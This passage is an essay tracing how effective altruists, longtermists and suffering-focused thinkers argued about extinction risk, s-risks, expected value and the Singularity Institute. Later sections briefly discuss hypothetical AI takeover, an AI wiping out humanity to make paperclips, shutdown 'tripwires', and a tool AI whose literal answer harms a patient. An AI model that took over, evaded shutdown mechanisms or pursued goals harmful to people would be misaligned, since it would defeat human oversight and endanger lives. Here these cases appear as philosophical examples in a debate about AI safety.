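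Bostrom used this to argue for safety, although it looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. He compared expected values, where an expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a settled future would last *T* years and produce the same value each year, and humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. A delay of *d* years loses *p × d* years' worth of value in expectation. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *T* years' worth. The loss equals the gain when *d* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ *p*.

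Galaxies last for billions of years. Assuming a span of one billion years, Bostrom's figures imply that a utilitarian should accept a delay of at least 10 million years in settling space if it cuts existential risk by one percentage point. People can realistically speed up or slow down settlement by only years or decades. On the same assumptions, a utilitarian should accept a ten-year delay to cut the risk by one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected well-being amounts in practice to "Minimize existential risk!"

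The number of stars multiplies both sides of this comparison between speed and safety equally, so it doesn't affect the result. It does matter when a donor compares safety with something like curing blindness, which benefits only people alive now or soon. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

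### Beckstead's thesis

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Rutgers University, developed the argument at much greater length. By the time MIRI interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Bostrom's institute.

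Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued as follows:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things we could do would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. One part in a million would be enough.
4. If the second and third premises are true, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do what is best for that course.
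5. So this is what matters most.

In support of the first premise, Beckstead suggested that it would be overconfident to give humanity's descendants less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, about as long as the Earth will remain habitable. If they did last that long, he would give them at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and surviving for 100 trillion years. Multiplying these two chances by 100 trillion years gives humanity an expected future of at least 10 billion years.

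The second premise takes us from the length of the future to its value, and for this Beckstead divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and made four assumptions:

- *Additionality.* A period in which people live good lives in a well-organised society is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- *Period Independence.* How much a good period adds to history does not depend on what happens in other periods. Suppose world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, and then learn that a vast and happy civilisation once existed elsewhere in the universe. It would be odd for them to decide that the system was now less important because there had already been so much value.
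- *Temporal Impartiality.* It makes no difference when a period occurs. If I leave broken glass in a forest, it is just as bad for a child to step on it in 110 years as in 10. An economist who discounted the future at 5% a year would have to call the later injury over a hundred times less bad.
- *Risk Neutrality.* An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. This is where critics who distrust tiny chances of huge gains usually object.

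Under these assumptions, the values of the periods can be added up. Ten billion years is 100 million centuries, so if future centuries go at least as well on average as the last one, the future is at least 100 million times as important as the past hundred years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years. Beckstead estimated that this is at least a hundred times as good as making the present century go twice as well, leaving aside any effects on later centuries. He thought humanity had probably already achieved reductions of this size, for example by tracking large asteroids and shrinking its nuclear arsenals.

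He did not agree with Bostrom that we should therefore concentrate on existential risk, because a lasting change in values or institutions might make the whole future slightly better without preventing any disaster, and might be easier to achieve. He called such changes, along with the prevention of existential disasters, "trajectory changes", and gave the framing of the US Constitution as a possible example. He was not very confident in his main claim and hoped only to show that it could well be true. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, named his thesis and Bostrom's 2003 paper as precedents for their argument. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

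### Why this is not an argument about pain

Beckstead quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. He could not have reached this conclusion by comparing the suffering in each war, because the deaths of the last 1% involve far less suffering than the deaths of the other 99%. In his view, the second war is so much worse because it also prevents the lives of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

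Bostrom also openly assumed that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since people generally think that most lives are worth living even now. Someone who, like Yudkowsky, valued friendship, noble character and beauty as well as happiness could accept his reasoning, provided that these goods still count in a very large population and in the distant future.

A person who counts only suffering must reject Additionality, because no century could be better than an empty one, which contains no suffering. Beckstead defended the assumption mainly against people who think that creating a happy person benefits nobody, and wrote that this was the only reason for denying it that he had in mind. Elsewhere in the thesis he acknowledged that some serious thinkers, including Schopenhauer, had wondered whether the world's suffering outweighs its good. He thought it does not,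 but left the question open.

The argument also led him to see preventing suffering on factory farms as much less important than before, relative to other causes, because he expected it to have little effect on the far future. It also seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, since richer countries produce more innovation. These conclusions are surprising from someone who had directed research at Giving What We Can, and they show that reducing suffering and preventing extinction can lead an altruist to rank causes very differently.

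### How settling space could increase suffering

Brian Tomasik, a contributor to Felicifia, also thought the future might be vast, but he was much more worried about what it would contain. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he revised until 2019, Tomasik (2011) estimated a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented.

Tomasik described several ways this could happen. People might introduce wildlife to other planets, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life, or an AI might simulate possible wars, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Advanced AI systems might also run huge numbers of small learning programs that resemble the pain mechanisms in our brains, which he called "suffering subroutines". He expected that the largest source of suffering might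 be something nobody had thought of.

Settlers might also relieve suffering, perhaps by rescuing animals on other planets. Tomasik answered that life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off. A civilisation that captured much more of that energy could run vastly more minds than had lived there before. Unless suffering was extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would rise even if the civilisation rescued every wild animal it found.

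Tomasik also considered whether aliens would settle the same region if humans did not. Suppose that settlement guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, settlement by aliens would cause 1 unit, and aliens would come in our absence with probability *P*. Human settlement then causes less suffering on average if *P* is above 0.5. But a rogue AI could take over, or competition could erode human values. If the chance of this is one half, and the result is as bad as alien settlement, human settlement causes 0.75 units on average, so *P* has to be above 0.75. Tomasik doubted that anyone could be so confident about aliens, but he thought the assumptions were shaky enough to leave him uncertain about the conclusion.

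Tomasik's 70% figure is a personal guess that depends largely on whether computer programs can suffer. It also covers only suffering, and he acknowledged that settling space would plausibly increase happiness too. A utilitarian who counts both could therefore accept his figure and still want humanity to spread.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

Tomasik's concerns became the main focus of the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the institute's case in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to all the future suffering we can expect to influence.

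Their example was an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk because it would involve far more misery than has ever existed on Earth. It is hardly an existential risk, because happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one and humanity would have largely fulfilled its potential.

Other s-risks are also existential risks. According to the LessWrong entry *Risks of astronomical suffering*, they fit Bostrom's definition because a future full of misery would drastically curtail humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor considered his definition unfortunate because it puts an empty universe and a universe full of agony in the same category. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), the host suggested extending Bostrom's scale of severity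 past "terminal" to "hellish". Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, had previously worked for MIRI, so the two concerns could appeal to the same person.

Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, others win great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst win suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether a ticket is worth buying depends on the prizes, their odds, and how much happiness the buyer thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

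### How much suffering should count

Suppose that humanity's survival would lead to 1,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, and that extinction would lead to none of either. Someone who gives each unit of suffering *w* times the weight of a unit of happiness would value survival at 1,000 − 10*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below 100. A classical utilitarian, for whom *w* is 1, would value survival at 990. Someone whose *w* is 150 would value it at −500 and so consider extinction the better outcome.

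The disagreement starts well before *w* reaches 100. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and a donor can fund one of two projects. The first raises that chance to 51%. The second doesn't change the chance of survival but halves future suffering if humanity survives.

| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Value of survival | Raising the chance of survival by one point | Halving future suffering |
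|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 960 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 50 | 500 | 5 | 125 |
| 150 | −500 | −5 | 375 |

Everyone in the table gains from the second project, and the first harms only the last person. But anyone who counts suffering at least four times as heavily as happiness would rather fund the second, even if they are very glad that humanity might survive. This threshold would be different with other figures.

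Two people with the same *w* can also disagree about the facts. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. With that ratio, *w* would have to exceed a million before survival became bad. Althaus and Gloor considered the estimate far too high. They agreed that the future would probably contain more happiness than suffering, if extreme cases of each count equally, but thought that believing such a lopsided ratio would require an enormous amount of evidence. They also pointed to factory farming, where technology has increased the suffering that humans inflict on animals.

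Whether people who want to reduce suffering should also want to prevent extinction depends on how much weight they give to suffering and on what the future is likely to be like. Members of the three groups disagreed about both.

### Ord's objections

Negative utilitarianism gives suffering priority over happiness. Ord was surprised to find that some of his friends in effective altruism held this view, and in February 2013 he published *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He distinguished four versions of the theory and thought it a bad one "to bet the future of our world on".

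A negative utilitarian who thinks only suffering counts would not mind if a utopia full of love and joy declined into a world where the only pleasures were muzak and potatoes, because nobody would suffer in either. Ord called this callous.

*Happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering.* On this view, we would have to reduce everyone in the utopia to a bland life of muzak and potatoes to stop one of them from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, even though that person thinks the smell of the rose is worth the pain.

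Ord argued against the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain extreme suffering. He imagined a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only a limited number of times worse than the one below it, then agony is only a limited number of times worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so a great deal more can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, one must accept either a sudden jump in badness somewhere in the series or a limit to the value that happiness can add.

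In the version with a weight *w*, suffering counts for more than happiness. Ord argued that this may not make sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If we define the units by moral importance, one unit of each matters equally and *w* is always 1. If we define them by how much they affect a person's well-being, a weight above 1 can make everybody worse off. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If *w* is 10, the suffering counts for 50 and outweighs the happiness, so it would be wrong to let people make the trade, even though they want it and would benefit from it.

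Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who works on the ethics of suffering, disputed most of this. Ord had written that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson named several who had endorsed it or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. He also thought that the threshold between mild and extreme suffering need not be sharp, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. Alternatively, the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If happiness can never be worth more than a million units in total, it cannot make up for suffering that is two million units bad, though it can make up for lesser suffering.

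On units, Knutsson replied that classical utilitarians have the same difficulty, since they need a common scale before they can say that happiness and suffering count equally. An EA Forum user called Benthamite proposed constructing one by defining a unit of happiness as the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and a unit of suffering as the brain that suffers the most, built from the same number. People can then meaningfully disagree about how many happy brains it takes to make up for one suffering brain.

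Ord's everyday examples of trading suffering for happiness, such as sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time, are less convincing than his other arguments. Knutsson pointed out that a healthy person may not really suffer during a sprint, and that missing the play might feel worse than the sprint. Ord's case in which everybody wants the trade is harder to explain away, because he stipulates that the suffering is real and worthwhile.

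Ord's objections to the first two versions are strong, but someone can reject both versions and still doubt that survival is the most important goal. In the table, a weight of 4 was enough to change which project came first. Ord accepted that relieving suffering is often more effective in practice than promoting happiness. He was defending the principle that the two count equally, and the idea that a happy future can be worth the suffering it contains.

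### Why suffering-focused authors do not want to hasten extinction

In the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the philosopher R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that its supporters ought to favour destroying the world. Ord repeated the objection. Knutsson answered that classical utilitarians face a similar problem, because their theory seems to permit killing everyone if equally happy or happier people replace them. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, reports that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the common objections have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism.

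Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique* of Ord's essay (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) added that people can give priority to reducing suffering without being utilitarians. They may also hold values that forbid killing, and several philosophers have held both views.

Tomasik's reasons were more practical. He thought opponents of space settlement had only a tiny chance of stopping it, and those who kept developing the technology would end up with most of the power. He also thought fighting them would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. He recommended a bargain in which suffering reducers let others pursue their hopes for space in return for stronger safeguards against future suffering. The two sides might even cancel donations that work against each other and give the money to a project they both support.

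Tomasik compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other in any single round, but both do better over time by cooperating. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first. Tomasik had initially resisted the idea of cooperating, and credited Carl Shulman, another Felicifia contributor, with changing his mind.

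Tomasik's case for restraint would be weaker if confrontation were more likely to succeed. Althaus and Gloor gave further reasons for restraint that do not depend on the balance of power. They accepted that other people's values often have their own legitimacy. They also thought that anyone unsure of their moral views has some reason to keep humanity's options open, so that later generations can reflect and choose.

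Human extinction might also fail to end suffering because AI could outlive us. As Tomasik pointed out, an AI that wiped out humanity to make paperclips would still need scientists, factories and robots, and some of these might be able to suffer. It might also run experiments on conscious creatures. Extinction caused by such an AI could therefore lead to a great deal of suffering.

For this reason Althaus and Gloor favoured what they called worst-case AI safety, which means working first on the failures that would cause the most suffering. Their examples include AI systems indifferent to the minds they create, and conflicts in which one side threatens to cause suffering to extort a more compassionate opponent. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that future leaders might cause suffering deliberately, as cruel dictators have done.

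They also drew on Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. They thought we will probably get them wrong, and that it may be easier to prevent a horrific outcome than to get them exactly right.

### Saving the people alive today

People can oppose extinction because it would kill everyone they know, without needing a theory about the far future. Bostrom discussed this third route in his 2003 paper under the heading of "person-affecting" views. On these views, roughly, we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if a possible person never exists.

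Bostrom first supposed that nobody now alive would live to see space settled. Sudden extinction would then cut short about six billion lives by an average of 40 years each, a loss of 240 billion years of life. He thought this a large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would therefore be very important but would not automatically take priority, and an altruist should work on whichever problem they could help with most.

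This argument is stronger the more likely a catastrophe is in the near future. If there is a 10% chance of everyone dying within the next few years, removing a tenth of that risk saves 60 million of Bostrom's six billion people in expectation. If the chance is one in a million, removing it completely saves 6,000. A donor can compare either figure with the lives the same money would save through a health charity. But on Beckstead's assumptions, even a reduction of one in a million is worth 10,000 years of civilisation, so the probability matters much less.

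This route is consistent with Singer's famine argument, which treats death as bad in itself. Someone who joined Giving What We Can to save children from malaria could move to AI safety without changing their values if they came to believe that AI might soon kill those same children. The route is less useful to someone who cares only about suffering. Ord observed that if most lives contain more bad than good, as many negative utilitarians believe, saving lives generally does harm, and the best healthcare system is one that saves as few people as possible.

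Concern for people alive today can also conflict with caution about technology. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would survive to enjoy an extraordinary future, perhaps because researchers find a way to stop ageing. They might then live for billions of subjective years. People who hoped for this would want to avoid extinction but also to make progress quickly, since around 150,000 people were dying every day. A utilitarian who counts all possible future people should always choose safety over speed, but someone who counts only present people has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that most of them will otherwise die of old age.

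### Where the goals coincide and where they conflict

The two goals coincide most clearly in efforts to make the future better if it happens. Tomasik recommended that suffering reducers focus on this rather than on whether there will be a future at all. Beckstead also argued that it is important for humanity's course to be as good as possible if it survives, and more important the more people there will be. In *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that the long-run future can still matter overwhelmingly to people who think that adding a happy life makes the world no better but adding a miserable one makes it worse. They have reason to prevent terrible lives in the future, though no reason to make sure that happy ones exist.

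Some work serves both goals. Althaus and Gloor thought that greater global stability would plausibly make humanity more likely to survive, and make the future better if it did. They said the same of some AI safety research, which might prevent an AI from killing everyone and from creating large numbers of suffering minds. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about s-risks could therefore fund such research together for different reasons.

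They would disagree about other projects. Disaster shelters might help humanity survive a catastrophe, but Althaus and Gloor feared that the survivors could rebuild a world with worse values and more dangerous arms races. Spreading humanity to other planets protects it against the loss of any one planet, but also multiplies the places where suffering can occur. Since money for AI safety is limited, donors must still choose between research that makes survival more likely and research on preventing the worst outcomes.

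## How did each group decide what was worth doing?

People in all three groups liked to compare their options numerically, and many believed that a stranger's life matters equally at any distance. They disagreed about how far to trust the numbers. GiveWell wanted evidence that a programme had already worked, but the Singularity Institute hoped to prevent an event that had never happened, so it had to argue from first principles.

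### Counting people

Ord estimated that his lifetime donations could cure 42,000 people of blindness. This is a simple example of the shared habit, since he counted each person equally, wherever they lived. The estimate depends on his figure of £24 per cure. If the true cost were £240, his donations would cure about 4,200 people, which is still remarkable for one academic.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, defended the same way of thinking. He drew on research into "scope insensitivity", the failure of people's feelings to grow with the size of a problem. In one study, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, people gave far more towards life-saving treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight that included that child, even though the treatment cost the same in both cases.

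Yudkowsky thought these results showed the brain's failure to multiply, not a deep truth about what children are worth. If a donor can either split $100 equally among five projects that save 5,000 lives each or give it all to one that saves 50,000, the single project saves twice as many people, even if five good deeds feel better than one. His slogan for such cases was "Shut up and multiply".

In the same essay he called himself a utilitarian, at least when something much more important than his own feelings was at stake. He still insisted that happiness was only one of many things worth wanting, because his utilitarianism was a claim about quantities. The value of a single event could be as complicated as anyone liked, and he would rather have music composed by people than by unfeeling programs. But a thousand independent events of the same kind were worth a thousand times as much as one.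 A person can accept this and still disagree with a classical utilitarian about what makes an event good.

### Torture and dust specks

Yudkowsky had pushed the principle to an extreme on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. He asked readers whether they would rather have one person horribly tortured for 50 years, or have 3^^^3 people each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. He ruled out side effects such as car crashes. The number 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

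If a speck does any harm at all, and harms to different people add up, then the specks are worse than the torture. Yudkowsky held back his own answer at first to avoid influencing anyone. Hanson replied that the answer was obviously torture, while many other readers thought the specks were just as obviously the right choice. A few months later, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky still favoured the torture or might have got the sums wrong. He stood by his answer and said he had picked a number large enough to make the sums unnecessary.

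Some readers objected that a speck is too slight to count. Others thought that suffering cannot be added up across people, because nobody experiences the total. One reader tried to answer both objections by pointing out that most of us would gladly blink to keep a speck out of our eye. Yet every extra blink very slightly raises the chance that a kidnapper catches us off guard and tortures us, and that increase is much larger than one in 3^^^3. So we already prefer a one in 3^^^3 chance of torture to a certain speck. If 3^^^3 people each took that chance, one of them on average would be tortured.

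The example is clever, but it equates a risk that people accept for themselves with the certain torture of someone who never agreed to it. Yudkowsky's own argument was that no value can have absolute priority over another. If preventing torture always came before preventing discomfort, every decision would depend on its effect on the risk of torture, however tiny, and discomfort would never count.

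People still argue about the case. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defended Yudkowsky's conclusion against Émile Torres, a prominent critic of these movements. The readers who chose the specks in 2007 were reading a rationalist blog, so people never had to multiply harms this way to belong. For a donor, the important part of Yudkowsky's view was that we should multiply by probability too, so a 50% chance of something bad should count exactly half as much as the certainty of it. Someone who accepts this without limit may fund a project that will almost certainly fail, if the possible benefit is big enough.

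### What counted as evidence

Karnofsky met people from the Singularity Institute early on and liked them. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that they thought critically about how to do as much good as possible, and that in this sense their values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

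GiveWell's preference for bednets over deworming illustrates the kind of evidence Karnofsky was looking for. Deaths can be checked, whereas figures for illness involve more guesswork. There was evidence from several randomised trials and national campaigns that nets against malaria mosquitoes saved lives. Deworming clearly reduced infections, but there was much less evidence that it made people healthier. Karnofsky knew of only one randomised study that also tried to measure the benefits to people who had not taken the drugs, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya.

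This preference divided effective altruists as well. In 2010 Will Crouch (later MacAskill) of Giving What We Can argued for the charity Deworm the World. A standard reference work on health spending put the cost of deworming at about $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life saved. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch reasoned that even if it wasted the rest, a year of healthy life would cost $3.40 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.60, slightly less than the most optimistic estimate for treating tuberculosis, so donors could support the charity without investigating the other 26%.

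Crouch's reasoning is fine if the $3.40 figure for deworming is right. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes "major problems" in a leading source of such estimates. In 2011 GiveWell checked the calculation behind the deworming figure and found several errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to about $326, nearly a hundred times as much.

Nobody could check the Singularity Institute's work in this way. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it started to behave unexpectedly. Tallinn conceded that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky replied that this difficulty was exactly his concern.

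### Why Karnofsky did not take estimates literally

In August 2011 Karnofsky turned these doubts into a general argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He was answering donors who ranked charities by estimated good per dollar, however rough the estimate.

One of his examples was the choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. It seems clear that the older one should rank higher. BeerAdvocate, a site where people rate beers, handles this problem by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Applied to the restaurants, its rule gives these scores:

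- *New restaurant:* (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97
- *Older restaurant:* (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews play the part of a prior, which is what we should expect before looking at the evidence about a particular case. With charities, the prior comes from everything we know about how much good people's actions usually do. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and the error in the estimate also follows a bell curve, then:

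adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A careful study estimates a project's value at 5, with an error of 1, so the adjusted value is 5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.5. A speculative calculation estimates another project's value at 100, with an error of 10, so the adjusted value is 100 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or just under 1. The first project is the better choice, even though the second project's original estimate was twenty times as high.

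This happens even if nobody has exaggerated. If 100 charities are each really worth 10 units, and an honest researcher's estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 17.5 on average. A donor who picks the top charity will therefore expect about 17.5 units and get 10. Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) explains.

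Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formula. In one of his examples, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess literally, you should let the child drown. Donors who reason this way also give charities no incentive to be open, since publishing details of their work can only lower a favorable estimate.

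Choosing the prior is difficult. David Barry, a reader of the blog, tried to reconstruct the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat one kind of worm, and assumed that only 5% of such charities did better. If the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, which he took to be GiveWell's view, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by only a factor of ten, which he took to be the view at Giving What We Can, a typical one spends $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate itself, but his example shows how two groups can use the same mathematics and recommend different charities.

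Karnofsky did not think anyone could write down a suitable prior for charity, so he relied on rules of thumb. He gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence supported, and he wanted more evidence when someone asked him to do more. He was slow to accept arguments that defied common sense.

In a comment on GiveWell's post, Ord agreed with much of it. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next one, and he said that Giving What We Can had been informally making this kind of adjustment since before its launch. He thought Karnofsky had confused two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate it. Karnofsky was not convinced that they agreed, because Giving What We Can's ranking of charities seemed to follow the reference work's figures exactly and he had seen no published analysis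 of how large the errors in those figures might be.

Amodei thought the practical question mattered as much as the philosophical one. Maximising expected value might be the right goal, but calculating it explicitly could be like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He doubted he would ever face a real choice between a charity fighting poverty and one reducing existential risk. The existential risks he then took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. He considered an asteroid impact very unlikely and noted that some money was already going towards preventing one. He thought nuclear war was probably best dealt with through the political system.

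Coverage Critic argues that it is a mistake to try to understand all uncertainty through precise probabilities. Karnofsky was less radical. He used probabilities to explain why shaky estimates should be heavily discounted, and then set the formula aside.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. In 2007 Yudkowsky turned this into a puzzle about a mugger. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You think this is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always threaten more people. Eventually the number of people multiplied by the tiny probability is worth more than five dollars.

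Karnofsky saw the same pattern in an argument he often heard about extinction. People told him saving the human race would be so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" made charities working on it the best ones to support. Bostrom's figures for the number of future lives make it easy to reason like this.

Defenders of such arguments often try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that their estimate is worthless, then point out that the remaining 0.01% still leaves a very large expected value. Karnofsky replied that this is not nearly cautious enough. If someone claims that an action is worth *X*, and the claim is so rough that its error is also *X*, then with a prior standard deviation of 1, his formula gives the action an expected value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1).

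| Claimed value (*X*) | Value if the claim has a 0.01% chance of being right | Value under Karnofsky's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A bigger threat lets the mugger win in the middle column but is worth less in the last column, because the claim is further from anything in our experience and no better supported.

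The result depends on the shape of the prior. Ord replied that in cases like the mugging the right distribution is neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The tails of a bell curve thin so quickly that, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is less than one in 10²³. A person with this prior will therefore attribute almost any evidence of such a value to error.

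If the prior instead has fatter tails, the chance of an action doing more than *X* units of good or harm might be 1 in *X*², or 1 in 100 for more than 10 units. With the same estimate of 100 and the same error of 10, the speculative project's adjusted value is then about 97 instead of 1.

Many rationalists had a particular reason to expect fat tails. They favoured a prior that gives more probability to simpler hypotheses, for instance by halving the probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe one. Writing "3^^^3 people" takes only a few more symbols than writing "a thousand people", so the probability falls by a modest factor while the stakes grow enormously. Even after this adjustment, paying the mugger still has the higher expected value.

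Karnofsky still thought that a normal or log-normal curve was reasonable even for existential risks. He also thought that most of his argument did not need one, and he was right about that, because people with fat-tailed priors still have to ask how large the error in an estimate is, and still have less reason to trust a made-up figure. But his formula does not solve Pascal's mugging, because it assumes that enormous effects practically never happen.

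### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend it. He posted it on LessWrong, among the Institute's supporters, and according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* it became the site's most upvoted article. Muehlhauser, who was running the Institute by then, had read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

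Karnofsky first doubted that anyone could make a superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Even if the Institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its AI was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have proved the wrong thing, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that would show only after it had started to change things. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes like this after decades of trying to prove their systems secure. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and learn from the results.

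Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was very hard and said he had never thought a proof would guarantee safety. He wanted to prove that an AI's goals would stay stable while it rewrote its own code, because he thought failure was certain without such a proof. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would overlook something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. Muehlhauser added that even a limited reduction in the danger would be worthwhile unless there was a safer way to build AI.

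Karnofsky also objected that the Institute had published practically nothing on what he believed was a safer kind of AI, and that it encouraged people to work on the more dangerous kind. He called the safer kind a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and displays the best, and the user decides whether to take it. The other kind, an agent, does the same calculation, then carries out the best action itself. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too, and that people could use it to help them design a safe agent.

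Yudkowsky answered that a tool sounds simple only when described in English. He argued that a program that plans better than any human will produce plans that humans can't check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer. Its designers also have to specify what makes a good answer, and they can get this wrong. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies, in effect, that the patient will soon die whatever happens, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

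He also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval, from trading programs to the systems that adjust a car's fuel mixture. He argued that it was unfair to blame the Institute for not having discussed this particular solution to the dangers of AI, because many well-known researchers had proposed an obvious solution and hardly any two had proposed the same one. He thought that building a safe tool would require the same specialists as building a safe agent.

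Muehlhauser worried about incentives, because even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might still build an agent. Karnofsky had expected this argument. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore the Institute's theories, so the world would need security measures to stop them. The replies weakened his claim that tools are a safe default, but they did not show that the Institute's own approach would work, or how anyone would find out before it was too late.

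His remaining objection was that the theory depended on a very specific story, in which AI suddenly jumps to superhuman ability. If less powerful software changed the world first, theories from 2012 might be useless by the time anyone needed them. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought there was over a 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

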